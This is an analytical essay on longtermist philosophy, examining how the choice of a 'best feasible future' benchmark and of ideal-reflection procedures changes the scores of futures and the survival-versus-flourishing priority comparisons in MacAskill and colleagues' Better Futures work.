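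Carlsmith compares us with an imaginary robot that has the goal "maximize paperclips" written in its software. Engineers could make the robot smarter and check that its goal hadn't changed. People have a tangle of desires, habits and principles, with no single place to look up what they value. Ideal reflection is supposed to turn these into a consistent set of values, so we can't use that set to check whether the reflection went wrong.

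Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Does an altruist's ideal reflection include reading it? Before reading it, she thinks it would brainwash her, but afterwards she would think it had shown her a better way to live.

On one view, a person reflecting ideally should read everything, but the order might matter. Someone who reads a novel before meeting an inspiring altruist could end up with different values from someone who reads it afterwards. Even with full information, she would still need to decide how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition that conflicts with it.

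People's circumstances could also affect the result of their reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare our judgements about ideal societies to the hedonic treadmill, in which people get what they wanted, raise their expectations and find that a lot is still missing. If so, people reflecting in common-sense utopia might score it much lower than we would. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that future people could engineer themselves or their children to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances, and those people might score their own world too high.

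We could let each person choose a procedure, but people may be torn about procedures too, and they can choose badly. We could instead use the procedure that their idealised selves would choose, but we would first need to know how to idealise them. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would elect. It also isn't enough for people to approve of a procedure after going through it, because someone could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips and believing that the brainwashing had enlightened you.

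Carlsmith's most promising reply is to tolerate some vagueness. Baldness has no exact boundary, but some people are definitely bald. Similarly, your possible idealised selves might disagree about many things and still nearly all agree that you shouldn't devote your life to eating bricks or torturing cats. A commenter on his essay suggests idealising in small steps, approving each step at the previous one and starting with obvious improvements such as removing the risk of extinction, but accepts that this soon raises hard questions about which kinds of idealisation are best.

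We can rule out terrible futures even if it is vague what ideal reflection would endorse, but we can't justify a precise score. A range is acceptable if all reasonable procedures for reflection give common-sense utopia a score between 0.7 and 0.8. But if their scores vary from almost 0 to 0.8, an author who reports a single number has implicitly chosen one of the procedures.

### Why should anyone listen?

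Even if every procedure gave the same answer, we might ask why that answer should matter to us. Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) discusses theories on which your good depends on what a fully informed version of you, an "Ideal Advisor", would recommend. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, summarises one of its arguments as follows. What is good for you has to connect with what you care about. To understand how your bluntness hurts your friends, your advisor needs empathy. If you lack empathy, you may care as little about the advisor's wishes as a person who hates chocolate cares what an imaginary chocolate-loving self would order.

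The philosopher David Sobel raises a related worry in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes. He argues that full information removes limitations that "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". An advisor without those limitations might not value things in anything like the way we do.

As an extreme case, Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines, which he says is "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. It might be, but Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become alien to him.

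One way to keep the advice relevant is to limit what the advisor knows. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a theory that uses everything a person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what my fully informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. Rosati also argues that full-information theories identify us with our current motives and so can't handle questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers this by counting our personal ideals among our motives.

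Limits like these help most with questions about a single life, which Rosati and Norlin were discussing. A benchmark for the whole future might depend on kinds of experience that no present human could understand. Trusting galaxy Joe risks filling the cosmos with mirrors, but if we trust only advisors who can explain themselves to us, we may rule out the best uses of the cosmos because we can't follow the explanation.

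A realist can simply reply that a future can be best whether or not anyone is moved by it. An antirealist has to say more. Carlsmith answers by treating idealised selves as advisors we may consult but need not obey. He trusts an imagined self that can travel anywhere and has unlimited patience but is no cleverer than he is, and his trust fades as the imagined self becomes stranger. This is a sensible way to use thought experiments about ideal reflection, but it means we partly choose the final standard. Two people who choose different advisors can therefore score the same future differently without either making a mistake.

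### Could anyone carry it out?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable. Gwern reconstructs his argument as a series of choices about how an advisor could compare possible lives. If she doesn't live them, she may miss things that only experience can teach. If she lives them one after another, she brings knowledge from earlier lives into later ones, so she no longer experiences them as an ordinary person would. If she loses her memory between lives, her judgements at different times may conflict, and it isn't clear how to combine them.

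Rosati doubts that such an advisor is possible. To advise someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and one of resolute obtuseness, the advisor would have to appreciate both fully. This would require her to change so completely from one to the other that she might have no settled personality with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine.

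Evaluating whole futures would be far more demanding. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the accessible universe could contain at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. An advisor who had to live every life in one such future would need at least that many years of experience, and she would also have to live every life in the other futures she compared.

Carlsmith raises another difficulty, which would remain even with unlimited time. Suppose ten copies of you think about a question for a thousand years, and another ten copies check each step. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, because a hundred more copies could always check the checkers, and a billion years might reveal an error that a thousand had missed.

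Gwern replies to Sobel by dropping the demand for an advisor who never makes mistakes, since no moral theory could meet it. A commenter adds that a theory doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. If some well-informed versions of you would recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither is better. Both replies are reasonable, but accepting the second means giving up completeness, which the gamble method requires to give every future a single score.

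A procedure might define a standard of value even if nobody can carry it out. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* says that ideal-advisor theories try to explain what is good, while coherent extrapolated volition is a way to find out. This distinction partly answers the objection that the procedure is impossible, because there can be a truth about what you would value even if nobody runs it. But anyone giving a score today still has to guess what the procedure's result would be.

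### One utopia, two standards

Suppose the actual future is a common-sense utopia around one star, and everyone agrees on the physics, the institutions and the probability of every other future. Suppose also that filling all 10²² reachable star systems with perfect societies is likely enough to be the benchmark, and that two procedures for ideal reflection differ in how they weigh simple principles against strong intuitions.

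One favours simplicity and leads people to a linear view, on which the utopia scores 10⁻²². The other gives more weight to the intuition that nobody should trade a wonderful society for a tiny chance of a vast one. It leads people to a low ceiling on the value that humanity can add. For illustration, let x be the number of common-sense utopias' worth of good, and let the value be

v(x) = x / (x + ¼)

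The utopia has x = 1 and a value of 1/1.25 = 0.8. The benchmark has x = 10²² and a value of almost exactly 1.

| Standard (illustration) | Value of the utopia | Value of the benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure that favours simplicity | 1 | 10²² | 10⁻²² |
| Procedure that favours intuition | 0.8 | almost 1 | 0.8 |

When they discuss moral uncertainty, Moorhouse and MacAskill also give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on a bounded view and use 0.0001 to represent its tiny value on an unbounded view. The people in the utopia have the same lives on both views, and the same futures were open to them.

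They see little reason to expect people's views to become more easygoing after much more reflection. Their main argument is that nearly all easygoing views have implausible consequences, such as a single star system tipping a cosmos from worthless to mostly great. But linear views have implausible consequences too, including a preference for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future over a guaranteed utopia. The two procedures differ in how they weigh one kind of implausibility against the other.

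Averaging doesn't avoid the choice. If we think each procedure is equally likely to be right and average the scores, we get 0.4. This assumes that the two views agree on how much better the benchmark is than extinction. Suppose instead that they agree on how much better the *utopia* is than extinction, and call that difference 0.8 on both. The benchmark is then worth 0.8 × 10²² on the linear view and about 1 on the other, for an average of 0.4 × 10²². The utopia's score falls to

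0.8 / (0.4 × 10²²) = 2 × 10⁻²²

Moorhouse and MacAskill find comparisons between moral theories "very thorny" and avoid strong conclusions. They suggest, though, that on the most plausible methods of comparison, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on unbounded views than on bounded ones. That would favour the lower score, although people who reject those methods could keep the 0.4.

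### An ideal ranking of likely futures

The definition of a best feasible future uses an idealised standard only to rank futures, by the correct moral view or the one we would hold after ideal reflection. The candidates come from the well-informed forecaster, who includes futures run by selfish, confused or unreflective people in proportion to how likely they are.

This combination is coherent. A village show can give a prize to the heaviest marrow even if none of the growers cares about weight. Weight determines the winner, but the growers' aims affect how heavy the winner is likely to be. The winner will probably be enormous if some of them are trying to grow a giant, but if they all care only about flavour, it may just be the marrow that got the most rain.

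The same applies to futures. Suppose people who hold the ideal standard sometimes shape the future and achieve a value of 1 when they do. When anyone else shapes it, they produce a value of 0.02 as a by-product of pursuing other things.

| Chance that people with the ideal standard shape the future (illustration) | Expected value | Benchmark | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030 | 1 | 3% |
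| 0.02% | 0.020 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.005% | 0.020 | 0.02 | 100% |

In the last row, people with the ideal standard are too unlikely to take charge to affect the 99.99th percentile. The best feasible future is then one in which nobody tries to do what is best, and a civilisation that reaches 2% of the possible value by accident counts as a eutopia. If people with the ideal standard did take charge, their future would score 50.

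Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the correct view, but they could reply that some group that holds it might gain enough power in far more than one future in 10,000. How likely this is depends on how much the group has to get right. Their essay discusses 13 issues on which future people could make a serious moral error, including population ethics, the treatment of digital beings, how to weigh suffering against happiness, and whether to lock in values before reflecting on them. If the group had an independent 50% chance of getting each issue right, its chance of getting all 13 right would be 1 in 8,192. Multiplying by an 80% chance of survival gives 1 in 10,240, slightly below the 1 in 10,000 needed to set the benchmark.

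Real moral questions differ from coin tosses because people who think carefully about one may do better on the others, and because some mistakes would lose only part of the value. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that their list is far from exhaustive, and every further question lowers the chance of getting them all right. The stranger and more exacting the ideal standard, the less likely anyone is to act on it. Even if galaxy Joe's standard is right, failing to build his mirrors doesn't lower our score if no likely future contains anyone who would build them.

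We could avoid this by ranking futures according to the values of the people who live in them, but then a society could get a perfect score by engineering its members to be satisfied with very little. We could also assume that ideally reflective people will be in charge. Greaves rejected a similar assumption about potential, because a permanent dictatorship stops looking like a disaster once we assume the dictators will do what is best.

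## How the benchmark affects priorities

The choice of benchmark affects the score we give a future, and it might also affect what we should do. MacAskill uses his low fraction to argue that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much effort as ensuring its survival. If a different benchmark can change his 10% to 1% or 80%, we need to know how much of his argument still holds.

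### Surviving times flourishing

MacAskill and Philip Trammell set out the argument formally in the 2025 supplement from Forethought. They write the expected value of the long-run future as a product:

EV = S × F

S is the probability that humanity reaches 2100 without being locked into a future of almost no value. F is the expected value of the future if that happens, as a fraction of the benchmark. Multiplying S by F relies on two simplifications. The first is that the future has a value of 0 if humanity fails this century. The second is that nothing we do now affects the chance of surviving later centuries, so that chance multiplies the value of every option equally and can be ignored when comparing options. F is also assumed to be positive, since otherwise survival would not be worth promoting.

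If we removed all the danger, S would rise to 1 and expected value would rise by (1 − S)F. If we instead guaranteed every surviving humanity a best feasible future, F would rise to 1 and expected value would rise by S(1 − F). The ratio of the second gain to the first is

R = S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, complete safety gains 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and complete flourishing gains 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. This ratio equals S/(1 − S) multiplied by (1 − F)/F, which here is 4 × 9. At S = 0.95 and F = 0.05 it is 19 × 19 = 361, and at S = 0.99 and F = 0.01 it is 99 × 99 = 9,801. MacAskill publishes these three ratios. The supplement adds a case with S at 0.65 and F at 0.5, where the ratio is only 1.9. It leans towards the higher figures and settles on a ratio of roughly 100.

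The two problems are the same size when S equals F. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a LessWrong post about the essays, MacAskill points out that if F is 10%, flourishing is the larger problem as long as the risk of catastrophe this century is below 90%. He adds that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. At a risk of 80%, flourishing is only 2.25 times as large a problem as survival.

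### The same futures with other benchmarks

Suppose the original benchmark is worth 100 units, so humanity can expect 10 if it survives. The table changes only which future scores 1. S stays at 0.8, and the possible futures and their probabilities stay the same.

| Benchmark (illustration) | F | Gain from complete safety | Gain from reaching the benchmark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 0.01 | 2 units | 792 units | 396 |
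| 200 units | 0.05 | 2 units | 152 units | 76 |
| 100 units | 0.1 | 2 units | 72 units | 36 |
| 50 units | 0.2 | 2 units | 32 units | 16 |
| 20 units | 0.5 | 2 units | 8 units | 4 |
| 12.5 units | 0.8 | 2 units | 2 units | 1 |

Complete safety is worth 2 units in every row because it raises humanity's chance of a future worth 10 units by 20 percentage points. The ratio changes only because the benchmark changes.

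Benchmarks that people might seriously defend differ enough to matter. MacAskill's range for F, 5–10%, gives ratios of 36 to 76. The institutional benchmark of 0.4 raises that range to as much as 12.5–25% and lowers the ratios to between 12 and 28. In the model that multiplies five independent qualities, the ratio is 57 if the benchmark is the 99.9th percentile, 78 if it is the 99.99th, and 124 if it is the maximum.

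A lower benchmark does not always reduce the ratio. If F is 10% only because humanity has a 10% chance of reaching the benchmark, ruling out the best futures leaves F at 10% and the ratio at 36.

The table also assumes that S doesn't depend on the benchmark, but under the supplement's definition it does. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near-worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the benchmark is 100%. With a higher benchmark, a future's value must therefore be further from zero to count as survival.

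Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of permanently getting a future worth 0.5 units, and a 50% chance of a future worth 15.7 units. Against a benchmark of 100, the 0.5-unit future scores 0.5% and counts as survival, so S is 0.8, F is 0.1 and the ratio is 36. Against a benchmark of 1,000, the same future scores 0.05% and counts as a failure to survive. S falls to 0.5, F is 0.0157, and the ratio is about 63, compared with 396 in the table. The problem of survival is larger because it now includes avoiding the 0.5-unit future.

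On a linear view with all 10²² reachable star systems in the benchmark, a humanity that settled permanently into common-sense utopia around one star would count as not having survived. MacAskill and Trammell don't discuss that case, but in the version Forethought posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they acknowledge that their dividing line can be unintuitive, since some AI takeovers count as failures to survive and others only reduce F. They considered drawing the line between futures that humans control and futures that humans don't, but found that boundary too blurry.

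The ratio can be negative. The supplement treats 100% as the ceiling on F, but a future better than the 99.99th percentile is worth more than 100%. In the earlier example, a tiny chance of a magnificent future produced an expected score of about 5,100%, or F = 51. With S at 0.8, the formula then gives a ratio of about −3.9, because reaching the "best feasible" future would make things worse on average.

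### What stays the same

MacAskill also makes a comparison that doesn't depend on the benchmark. If S is 0.8, raising F from 10% to 12.5% does as much good as removing the whole 20% risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 are both 0.1. The same 25% improvement would raise F from 1% to 1.25% if the benchmark were ten times higher, or from 80% to 100% if it were one eighth as high, and in both cases it would still do as much good as removing the risk.

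To see why, recall that F is f / f*, the expected value of the future divided by the benchmark, so EV = S × f / f*. Since f* is the same for every option, dividing by it can't change which option is best. For small changes,

ΔEV / EV ≈ ΔS / S + Δf / f

and the benchmark has disappeared. A project that raises S from 0.8 to 0.81 increases expected value by 1.25%. It is worse than one that raises f by 2%, whether the author's benchmark is a well-run Earth or 20 billion galaxies.

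Comparing percentage points of S and F can mislead, because the size of a point of F depends on the benchmark. The supplement notes that, with S at 80% and F at 10%, one extra percentage point of F does eight times as much good as one extra point of S. With a benchmark ten times higher, it would do 80 times as much. But an extra point of F would then mean 10 units of value instead of 1, and those units would be no easier to produce.

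The equivalence assumes that S and F are independent. MacAskill and Trammell suspect they aren't, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. They imagine two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. If our work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance we are in the badly run state, since 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95. The future we saved then has an expected F of only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

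In this example, removing all the risk raises expected value from 9.62% of the benchmark to 10%, an improvement of about 4% instead of a quarter. Changing the benchmark, by contrast, can't affect the value of safety work at all.

We have to use the same benchmark throughout. *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays (MacAskill 2025), addresses this in a footnote. If we worked out a new benchmark for the badly run state, and its 99.99th percentile was only 5 units, that state's expected future of 1 unit would score 20%. This is twice the original 10%, although the future is worth a tenth as much as the original.

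The correlation could also run the other way, so that the worlds most in need of saving have unusually good prospects. If computers can do far more with a given amount of processing than we think, dangerous AI may arrive sooner, but a good civilisation could also create more value with the same machines. MacAskill and Trammell find this less convincing than their argument about badly run worlds, because it isn't clear how strong either link is.

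### From the size of a problem to the value of work on it

Even if one problem is 36 times larger than another, an extra year of work on it may not do 36 times as much good. The ratio compares eliminating every risk with ensuring a best feasible future whenever humanity survives, and nobody can do either. To set priorities, we need to know how much of each gap we could close.

MacAskill and Trammell therefore consider three things: the scale of a problem, how neglected it is and how tractable it is. The benchmark obviously affects scale, but it also affects tractability if that means the share of the problem that a given effort would solve. Suppose some project raises the expected value of surviving futures from 10 units to 11. With a benchmark of 100 units, 90 are missing and the project closes 1/90 of the gap. With a benchmark of 1,000 units, it closes 1/990 of the gap. Multiplying by the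 ratios in the table gives

36 × 1/90 = 396 × 1/990 = 0.4

so the project does 40% as much good as eliminating the risk, under either benchmark. Someone who replaces 36 with 396 but keeps the same estimate of tractability has made the project look eleven times better without changing what it achieves.

The supplement's rough guess is that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these roughly cancel. With a scale advantage of about 100, that makes work on flourishing about 100 times better than work on survival, or between 10 and 1,000 times better if we combine the ends of the ranges. But the supplement concludes only that flourishing is at least a roughly comparable priority. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and says it is why he isn't confident that flourishing should come first.

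There is a fairly strong case that making the best use of distant galaxies is more neglected than preventing human extinction. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. They spend far less, but they do want to avoid such a catastrophe and could act on that desire as the dangers become clearer. Hardly anyone has a comparable desire to see distant galaxies put to their best use.

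Improving the long-run future may be harder than preventing catastrophes. Informing people about a danger they already want to avoid is probably easier than making them care about something new. A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for space or digital minds need wide agreement. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has become much more capable, which could make early work irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell reply that preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics seemed hopeless a decade ago, but researchers then found promising approaches and founded organisations to pursue them.

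They also argue that tractability rarely varies by more than about a factor of 100 among problems we can work on at all. Suppose each doubling of the resources spent on a typical problem solves another 10% of it. If a problem were ten times less tractable, solving 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If it were ten times more tractable, one doubling would solve it completely, and large, neglected problems that easy must be rare.

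However, this argument can't be right for every benchmark. On a linear view, an achievement as good as a thousand common-sense utopias closes only about 10⁻¹⁹ of the gap to a perfectly used cosmos. Raising the benchmark makes the problem larger and less tractable by the same factor, and there is no limit to how far this can go. A general rule about tractability is useful only if the size of the problem is related to what people could do about it.

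### Maximising the chance of an OK outcome

The benchmark can affect decisions when a rule uses a threshold. Under Bostrom's *Maxipok* principle, altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In 2003 he wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk.

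MacAskill and Assadi argue against Maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026. In one of their examples, governments can form a strong world government that reduces the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0. It would also make the world less diverse and more authoritarian, which would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value if we do, with the subscript 0 for doing nothing and 1 for acting. The gain from acting is

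ΔEV = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. Here they are 0.01K₀ and −0.05K₀, so the world government makes the future worse by 0.04K₀. Someone following Maxipok would still choose it, because the rule is based only on existential impact.

That verdict is the same under any benchmark, because 0.95 is less than 0.99 in any units. But Maxipok's advice can change with the benchmark if "OK" means reaching at least 0.1% of it, as in the supplement. Suppose a cautious policy gives a 99% chance of a future worth 1 unit, a bold policy gives a 50% chance of a future worth 100 units, and both otherwise lead to extinction. If the benchmark is 100 units, both futures are OK and Maxipok recommends the cautious policy. If the benchmark is 10,000 units, the 1-unit future reaches only 0.01% of it and is not OK, so Maxipok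 recommends the bold policy. Under either benchmark, the expected value is 0.99 units for the cautious policy and 50 units for the bold one.

Maxipok would rarely go wrong if the value of nearly all likely futures clustered either near zero or around a single high value, and nothing we did could move outcomes outside those clusters. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim *Dichotomy*. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely scenarios divide sharply into very good and very bad ones.

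One argument for Dichotomy is that civilisations that become good enough tend to keep improving, so one that achieves 1% of the possible value might eventually reach 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator. He might avoid moral knowledge to keep his aims from changing, or he might acquire it and not care. His society could then settle permanently at almost any level of value.

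They also reject two defences based on the nature of value. If value had a low upper limit, many futures would come close to it, but bad futures could still vary enormously if there is no limit to how bad they can be. And even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the others, different groups could control different shares of the cosmos, which would produce futures at every level in between.

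Uncertainty also seems to count against Dichotomy, because averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one leaves some probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that this argument is incomplete, because if the best futures are far better if Dichotomy is true, those possibilities could dominate the average.

A very high benchmark can make Dichotomy look more plausible than it is. Suppose the likely futures are worth 1, 10 and 100 units. Against a benchmark of 100 they are clearly different, but against a benchmark of a million they all score 0.01% or less and look like one cluster near zero. Dichotomy also requires a substantial chance of reaching a high cluster near the benchmark. If that chance is one in a billion, the high cluster adds only 0.001 units to the expected value, and the difference between 1 and 100 matters far more.

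Another possible defence of Maxipok is that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would favour preventing the end of human-originating civilisation, which is a narrower aim than preventing existential catastrophes. They also reject the premise, because they think some values, institutions or divisions of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

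Their alternative is to work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. The supplement's threshold for survival is also 0.1%, but of the benchmark. The grand-challenges rule avoids the problem because a share of expected value stays the same whichever benchmark we choose.

### Weighing one moral view against another

Rescaling doesn't change our decisions when we apply the same factor to everything, but it can when we are unsure which moral view is correct and rescale only one of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* with three utilitarian views, each with a one-third chance of being right.

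| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The second row averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, so on this average the utopia is as good as a 53.3% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. Like the earlier average of two procedures, this one assumes that the difference in value between the best feasible future and extinction is the same on every view, although each view fixes only the ratios within its own column.

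The assumption has the strange consequence that learning the universe is a billion times larger reduces the unbounded view's weight a billionfold in decisions about benefits of a known size. This could reverse a decision. Suppose a project is as good as ten extra utopias, or 0.001, on the unbounded view, but is a loss of 0.0001 on each of the two bounded views. The average is (0.001 − 0.0002)/3, which is positive, so we should go ahead. If we then learn that the universe is a billion times larger, ten utopias are worth only 10⁻¹² on the unbounded view. The average becomes negative and we should cancel the project, even though its effects would be the same.

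Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two better methods. One, *variance normalisation*, rescales the views so that value has the same spread on each, across some fixed distribution of outcomes. No view then has higher stakes than the others in general. The distribution has to stay fixed because, if we updated it to include the larger universe, value would become more spread out on the unbounded view and we would have to scale that view down again.

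The *pairwise* method rescales views so that each pair matches where the two plausibly agree. Suffering counts linearly on both the unbounded view and the view that is bounded only above, so the worst feasible future is plausibly equally bad on both. We therefore multiply the unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded views plausibly agree about good futures, so their columns stay as they are. On the unbounded view, the best feasible future is now worth 10,000 and common-sense utopia is worth 1. A larger universe would not change the value of that utopia, so the hypothetical project would still go ahead.

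Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the methods on two options:

- The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

The next table illustrates this choice using the numbers above, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. Variance normalisation here assumes that the four outcomes are equally likely. In every row, the combined value is 0 for extinction and 1 for the best feasible future.

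| Method (illustration) | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Variance | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Under the first method, the upside-focused option is bad by hundreds of times the value of the best feasible future, because the view that is bounded only above gives so much weight to dystopia. Under the pairwise method, the same option is ten times better than the safe one. Variance normalisation gives the two options similar values. The safe option is slightly better in Moorhouse and MacAskill's calculation and slightly worse here, so which option ranks higher depends on the assumed distribution of outcomes.

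Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the unbounded view should have the most influence on choices among options that are all better than extinction, because both of the better methods raise its stakes. They mention a reply in a footnote. If we knew nothing about the universe, people with unbounded views would want most of their influence in the possible universes where they could create the most value, which might be far larger than ours. On that approach, they should have very little influence in our universe.

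*Beyond Existential Risk* raises a deeper problem for methods that give more weight to views with higher stakes. Suppose we give a 10% chance to a view on which the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than ordinary uses, and a 1% chance to a view on which it is 100,000 times better. If both views agree about the value of ordinary uses, they add 100 and 1,000 to the expected value of the best use, so the less likely view matters more. An even more extreme view could matter more still, and the expected value may have no finite limit. Fixing the value of the best feasible future at 1 on every view prevents this, but has the drawback that how much each view counts then depends on the size of the universe.

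### Tiny fractions and ambitious aims

In April 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week to the essays, and Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers to question Moorhouse. One reader expected future people to be so different from us that the future would be neutral in expectation. Moorhouse responded by warning about the "missing mood" in tiny scores such as one hundred-thousandth.

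His warning also applies to the model of S and F. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the benchmark is at 0.001%, far below the supplement's threshold of 0.1%, so the model groups it with extinction. That approximation is harmless when comparing such a future with the benchmark. But if humanity's realistic choice were between that future and extinction, the model would value both at about zero, leaving out everything the future's inhabitants would have.

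Another reader questioned the aim of reaching the best futures. The essays compare humanity to an expedition looking for a small island. The reader agreed that near-best futures are a narrow target but preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. If we will probably miss the island whatever we do, the reader suggested, we could improve the ship and head for somewhere good that we can reach.

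Moorhouse accepted that the island analogy was misleading, since it matters how things go on board and possible futures may not divide neatly into success and failure. He defended aiming for great futures as a rule of thumb that, like Maxipok, is useful only if it approximates maximising expected value. He agreed that the rule could fail, for example by favouring a plan to concentrate power and hope whoever gets it makes the right decisions.

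The benchmark could cause that failure in the earlier choice between shared power, which guaranteed a future worth 0.1, and a random dictator, who had a 1% chance of producing a future worth 1. If the benchmark is 1, only the dictator can produce a mostly-great future, so anyone maximising the chance of one should choose the dictator. If the benchmark is 0.2, shared power is certain to achieve half of it, so the same person should choose shared power. In both cases, shared power has ten times the expected value.

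Moorhouse hopes that aiming for the best futures and improving mediocre ones will usually require similar actions, and he notes that concentrating power looks bad for both. The reader replied with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that moving toward the best achievable outcome sometimes means moving away from the best possible one.
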